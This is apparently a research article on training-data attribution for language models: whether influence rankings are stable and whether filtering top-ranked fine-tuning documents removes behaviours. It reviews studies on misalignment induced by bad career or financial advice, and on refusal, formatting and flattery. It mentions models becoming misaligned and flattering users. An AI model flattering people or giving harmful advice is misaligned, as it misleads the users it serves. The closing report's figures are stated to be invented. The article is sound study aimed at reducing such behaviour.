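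Describing which kinds of documents are influential requires stable groups and a comparison with the rest of the data. Paulo and colleagues print the ten most and the ten least influential examples of bad career advice. Four of the top ten tell the user to skip courses, certificates or formal education, but so do two of the bottom ten, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 31% of the time. The lists are therefore weak evidence that this kind of advice drives misalignment. Paulo and colleagues do not claim that it does, and they say they have found no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

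A better basis for such a claim is the ratio that Bouadi and colleagues use, a group's share of the top documents divided by its share of the whole dataset. This ratio should stay above 1 when the prompts change, but even then it does not establish an effect on training. In their study, tasks with misleading shortcuts appeared at 1.81 times their base rate in the top 5% ranked by TracIn, which sums gradient similarities over several checkpoints, and at 1.60 times in the top 5% ranked by influence functions. Yet removing the shortcut tasks that TracIn ranked highest had a slightly smaller effect, relative to removing random shortcut tasks, than removing those that influence functions ranked highest.

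To support a claim about filtering, the researcher should check that the outcome is stable by retraining without the top documents from each of at least two prompt sets and measuring the behaviour on prompts from neither. A stable ranking cannot replace this test. Bouadi and colleagues found that rankings based on the similarity of internal representations correlated at 0.70 across seeds and checkpoints, but removing the top 10% did less damage than removing a random 10%.

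### If filtering works anyway

For claims about filtering, overlap between lists is irrelevant if removing either list fixes the model. Paulo and colleagues obtained similar results after retraining with rankings from different groups of questions, and low overlap between those rankings would not weaken that finding.

The objection applies only after someone has tested lists from different prompts. One successful removal shows that one list works, but another team's prompts might produce a list that does not. Success also does not justify quoting individual documents, since many lists may work equally well. When filtering fails, the stability of the ranking helps explain why.

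### Seven behaviours in OLMo 3

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee describe trying to remove seven behaviours from a version of OLMo 3 7B by filtering its fine-tuning data. The behaviours included bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They took the model as it was before fine-tuning and trained it on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the original fine-tuning data. They wrote 100 questions and a scoring rubric for each behaviour.

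They ranked all the documents with EK-FAC, with methods based on internal activations, with probes, and with a language model that read each document. They then removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the results with those from removing the same number of documents at random. Except for refusal, targeted removal was generally no better than random removal.

The text of the post mentions no resampling of the questions and no comparison of rankings from different questions. This makes the failure hard to interpret. Suppose that the documents' effects on a behaviour add up and that scores and effects are roughly normally distributed. Removing the top $m$ documents then changes the behaviour, beyond what a random removal does, by about

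$$m\,i\,v\,\sqrt{R}\,\sigma.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the documents' true effects, $R$ is the reliability of the ranking, and $v$ is the correlation between the true effects and the scores that unlimited prompts would give. The factor $i$ depends only on the share of documents removed and is about 1.8 when that share is the top 10%.

A null result shows only that the product is small. This can happen because the behaviour is spread evenly over the data, which makes $\sigma$ small and means no ranking will help, or because the ranking is unstable, which makes $R$ small and means more prompts might help. For example, a ranking with $R=0.04$ and $\sigma=1$ has the same expected effect as a perfectly reliable ranking with $\sigma=0.2$. Raising the first ranking's reliability to 0.90 would increase its expected effect almost fivefold, but the second ranking has no reliability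 left to gain.

With 100 questions, the reliability would be about 0.76 if the questions varied as much as the factual questions that Ruis and colleagues put to their larger model, but about 0.10 if they behaved like the refusal surrogate of Habibi and colleagues. Comparing split halves of the questions would show which figure is closer.

Other evidence in the post favours the view that most of these behaviours are spread out or were present before fine-tuning. Six of the seven appeared when Rosser and Lee trained on narrow slices of the data, such as coding problems alone, although bold formatting and validating feelings were weaker. Refusal did not increase. The language model that read the documents also failed, and its ranking could not have changed with the test questions because it used only a written description of the behaviour. However, it was instructed that most ordinary coding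 answers should score zero, so it would probably have missed behaviours that such answers teach. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* discusses seven possible explanations for similar failures. It traces two odd traits of a fine-tuned Gemini model, one of them confusion about the date, largely to the teacher model that supplied the fine-tuning data. If every document carries a little of the teacher's behaviour, $\sigma$ will again be small.

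The case of "your feelings are valid" is less clear. Further tests suggested that the model learned this habit during fine-tuning, but removing 2,500 documents did not reduce it. Only about 0.2% of the documents, or some 50, contain a similar phrase. The rankings may have missed most of those 50, or documents without the phrase may also have taught the habit. The post could help distinguish these explanations by reporting how many of the 50 were among the 2,500 removed, and how often each is selected when the ranking uses a random half of the questions.

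EK-FAC also did poorly in a test where the source of the behaviour was known. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless documents, and training on the mixture produced a misalignment rate of 18.7%. Removing the half that EK-FAC ranked highest eliminated 71% of the bad advice but lowered the rate only to 12.2%, compared with 13.9% after random removal. Its failure on the seven behaviours could therefore be due to a low $v$ or a low $R$, not only a low $\sigma$. Filtering with the language model removed 97% of the bad advice and brought the rate to zero, but bad financial advice is easy to recognize by reading.

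The measured outcomes are also noisy. The post lists 701 responses for the seven behaviours, or about one per question. At a true rate of 50%, a rate based on 100 single answers has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between two models can have a standard error of about 7 points. One apparent success, using a probe to remove references to ethical frameworks, seems to have come from a retraining run that went badly, because that model also scored like the untuned one on the other behaviours.

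A reader's comment on the post illustrates why the full list of questions matters. In a quick replication with Claude's help, the reader could not reproduce the reported rise in bold formatting from 29% before fine-tuning to 96% after it. The reader measured 69% for the untuned model and suspected that the distribution of questions was different. With that baseline, fine-tuning would account for a rise of about 27 points instead of 67, leaving much less for any filter to remove. The comment is informal, and the reader warned that the replication might be subtly wrong.

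### What the studies disclose

| | Habibi and colleagues | Paulo and colleagues | Rosser and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 11,000 from named datasets, with data released | All 44 printed | 100 per behaviour, with examples |
| Answers per prompt used for attribution | None (log-probability of one phrase) | 10 | Not stated |
| Agreement between rankings from different prompts | Two overlapping sets and a mixed one | None given | None given |
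| Inclusion frequencies | None | None | None |
| Control with random removal | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training runs per condition | 1 | 12 | Not stated |

The refusal study reports more about the rankings than the bad-advice study, which reports more about outcomes. Both could add the missing figures with little extra work. Habibi and colleagues scored their 200 training pairs on three random sets of 2,000 harmful prompts but give no correlations between the resulting rankings. Their pool of 5,500 harmful prompts is also large enough for two sets of 2,750 with no prompts in common. Paulo and colleagues ranked their examples separately with three groups of questions that do not overlap, so the three pairwise correlations between these rankings would show how much the type of question changes the ranking.

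Both studies print their judge's instructions, and Habibi and colleagues state that their retraining experiment draws its selection and test prompts from overlapping pools. They also withhold the harmful completions they generated, which is reasonable for safety. A score matrix would help in such cases, because a reader can resample it without seeing the completions or the training texts.

### The cost of checking

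Resampling the prompts requires no training runs, but researchers may also object that the checks that involve retraining are too expensive. Rosser and Lee report that retraining accounted for most of their time and costs. Comparing the removal of each of two lists with random removal takes 36 training runs at the 12 runs per condition that Paulo and colleagues used.

Rosser and Lee's EK-FAC run took about two hours on eight H200 processors. Most of the computation went into fitting the curvature approximation to the training data. This fit does not depend on the behaviour, so it need not be repeated for new questions. Separate scores for all 700 questions would take up only about 70 MB.

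Researchers should therefore run the inexpensive checks before retraining. If attributions from two halves of the prompt set barely agree, the money is better spent on more prompts than on a retraining experiment that nobody could interpret if it failed. A researcher who can afford only some of the checks should at least publish the prompts, the counts and the split-half agreement.

### A filled-in report

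All the numbers in this example are invented. It concerns flattery in a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Source A: 120 scenarios by two staff members. Source B: 60 scenarios from user conversations. Full lists attached |
| Counts | One wording per scenario, 10 completions each; 9 scenarios in A and 4 in B had no variation in score |
| Method | Judge-based gradient, EK-FAC, positive scores strengthen flattery |
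| List lengths | 100 for reading and 600 for removal, fixed before scoring |
| Agreement within A | Halves of 60 correlate at 0.80 (0.89 corrected); overlap at 100 is 0.41 |
| Agreement within B | Halves of 30 correlate at 0.65 (0.79 corrected) |
| Agreement between A and B | Correlation 0.63 (0.75 corrected) |
| Inclusion in the top 100 | 20 examples enter it in at least 90% of half-sets from A |
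| Groups | Of 25 topics fixed in advance, praise for business plans ranks first in 97% of half-sets from A and 93% from B |
| Reference points | Chance overlap 0.02; correlation with a ranking for bullet points 0.12; correlation between training seeds 0.81 |
| Flattery on 60 new scenarios, five runs each | All data 42%; random 600 removed 41%; A's top 600 removed 33%; B's top 600 removed 34%; standard deviation between runs 1.5 points |
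| Data | Score matrix of 6,000 by 180 attached |

The corrected correlation of 0.75 means that the choice of source would still affect the ranking even if both sources had unlimited prompts. Because the overlap is only 0.41, the top 100 should not be presented as the examples responsible for flattery. The results would support this statement: "Examples that praise business plans rank highest for flattery under both prompt sources. Removing either source's top 600 examples reduces flattery on new scenarios by 7 to 8 points more than random removal does. However, only 20 examples reliably stay in source A's top 100 when its scenarios are resampled."
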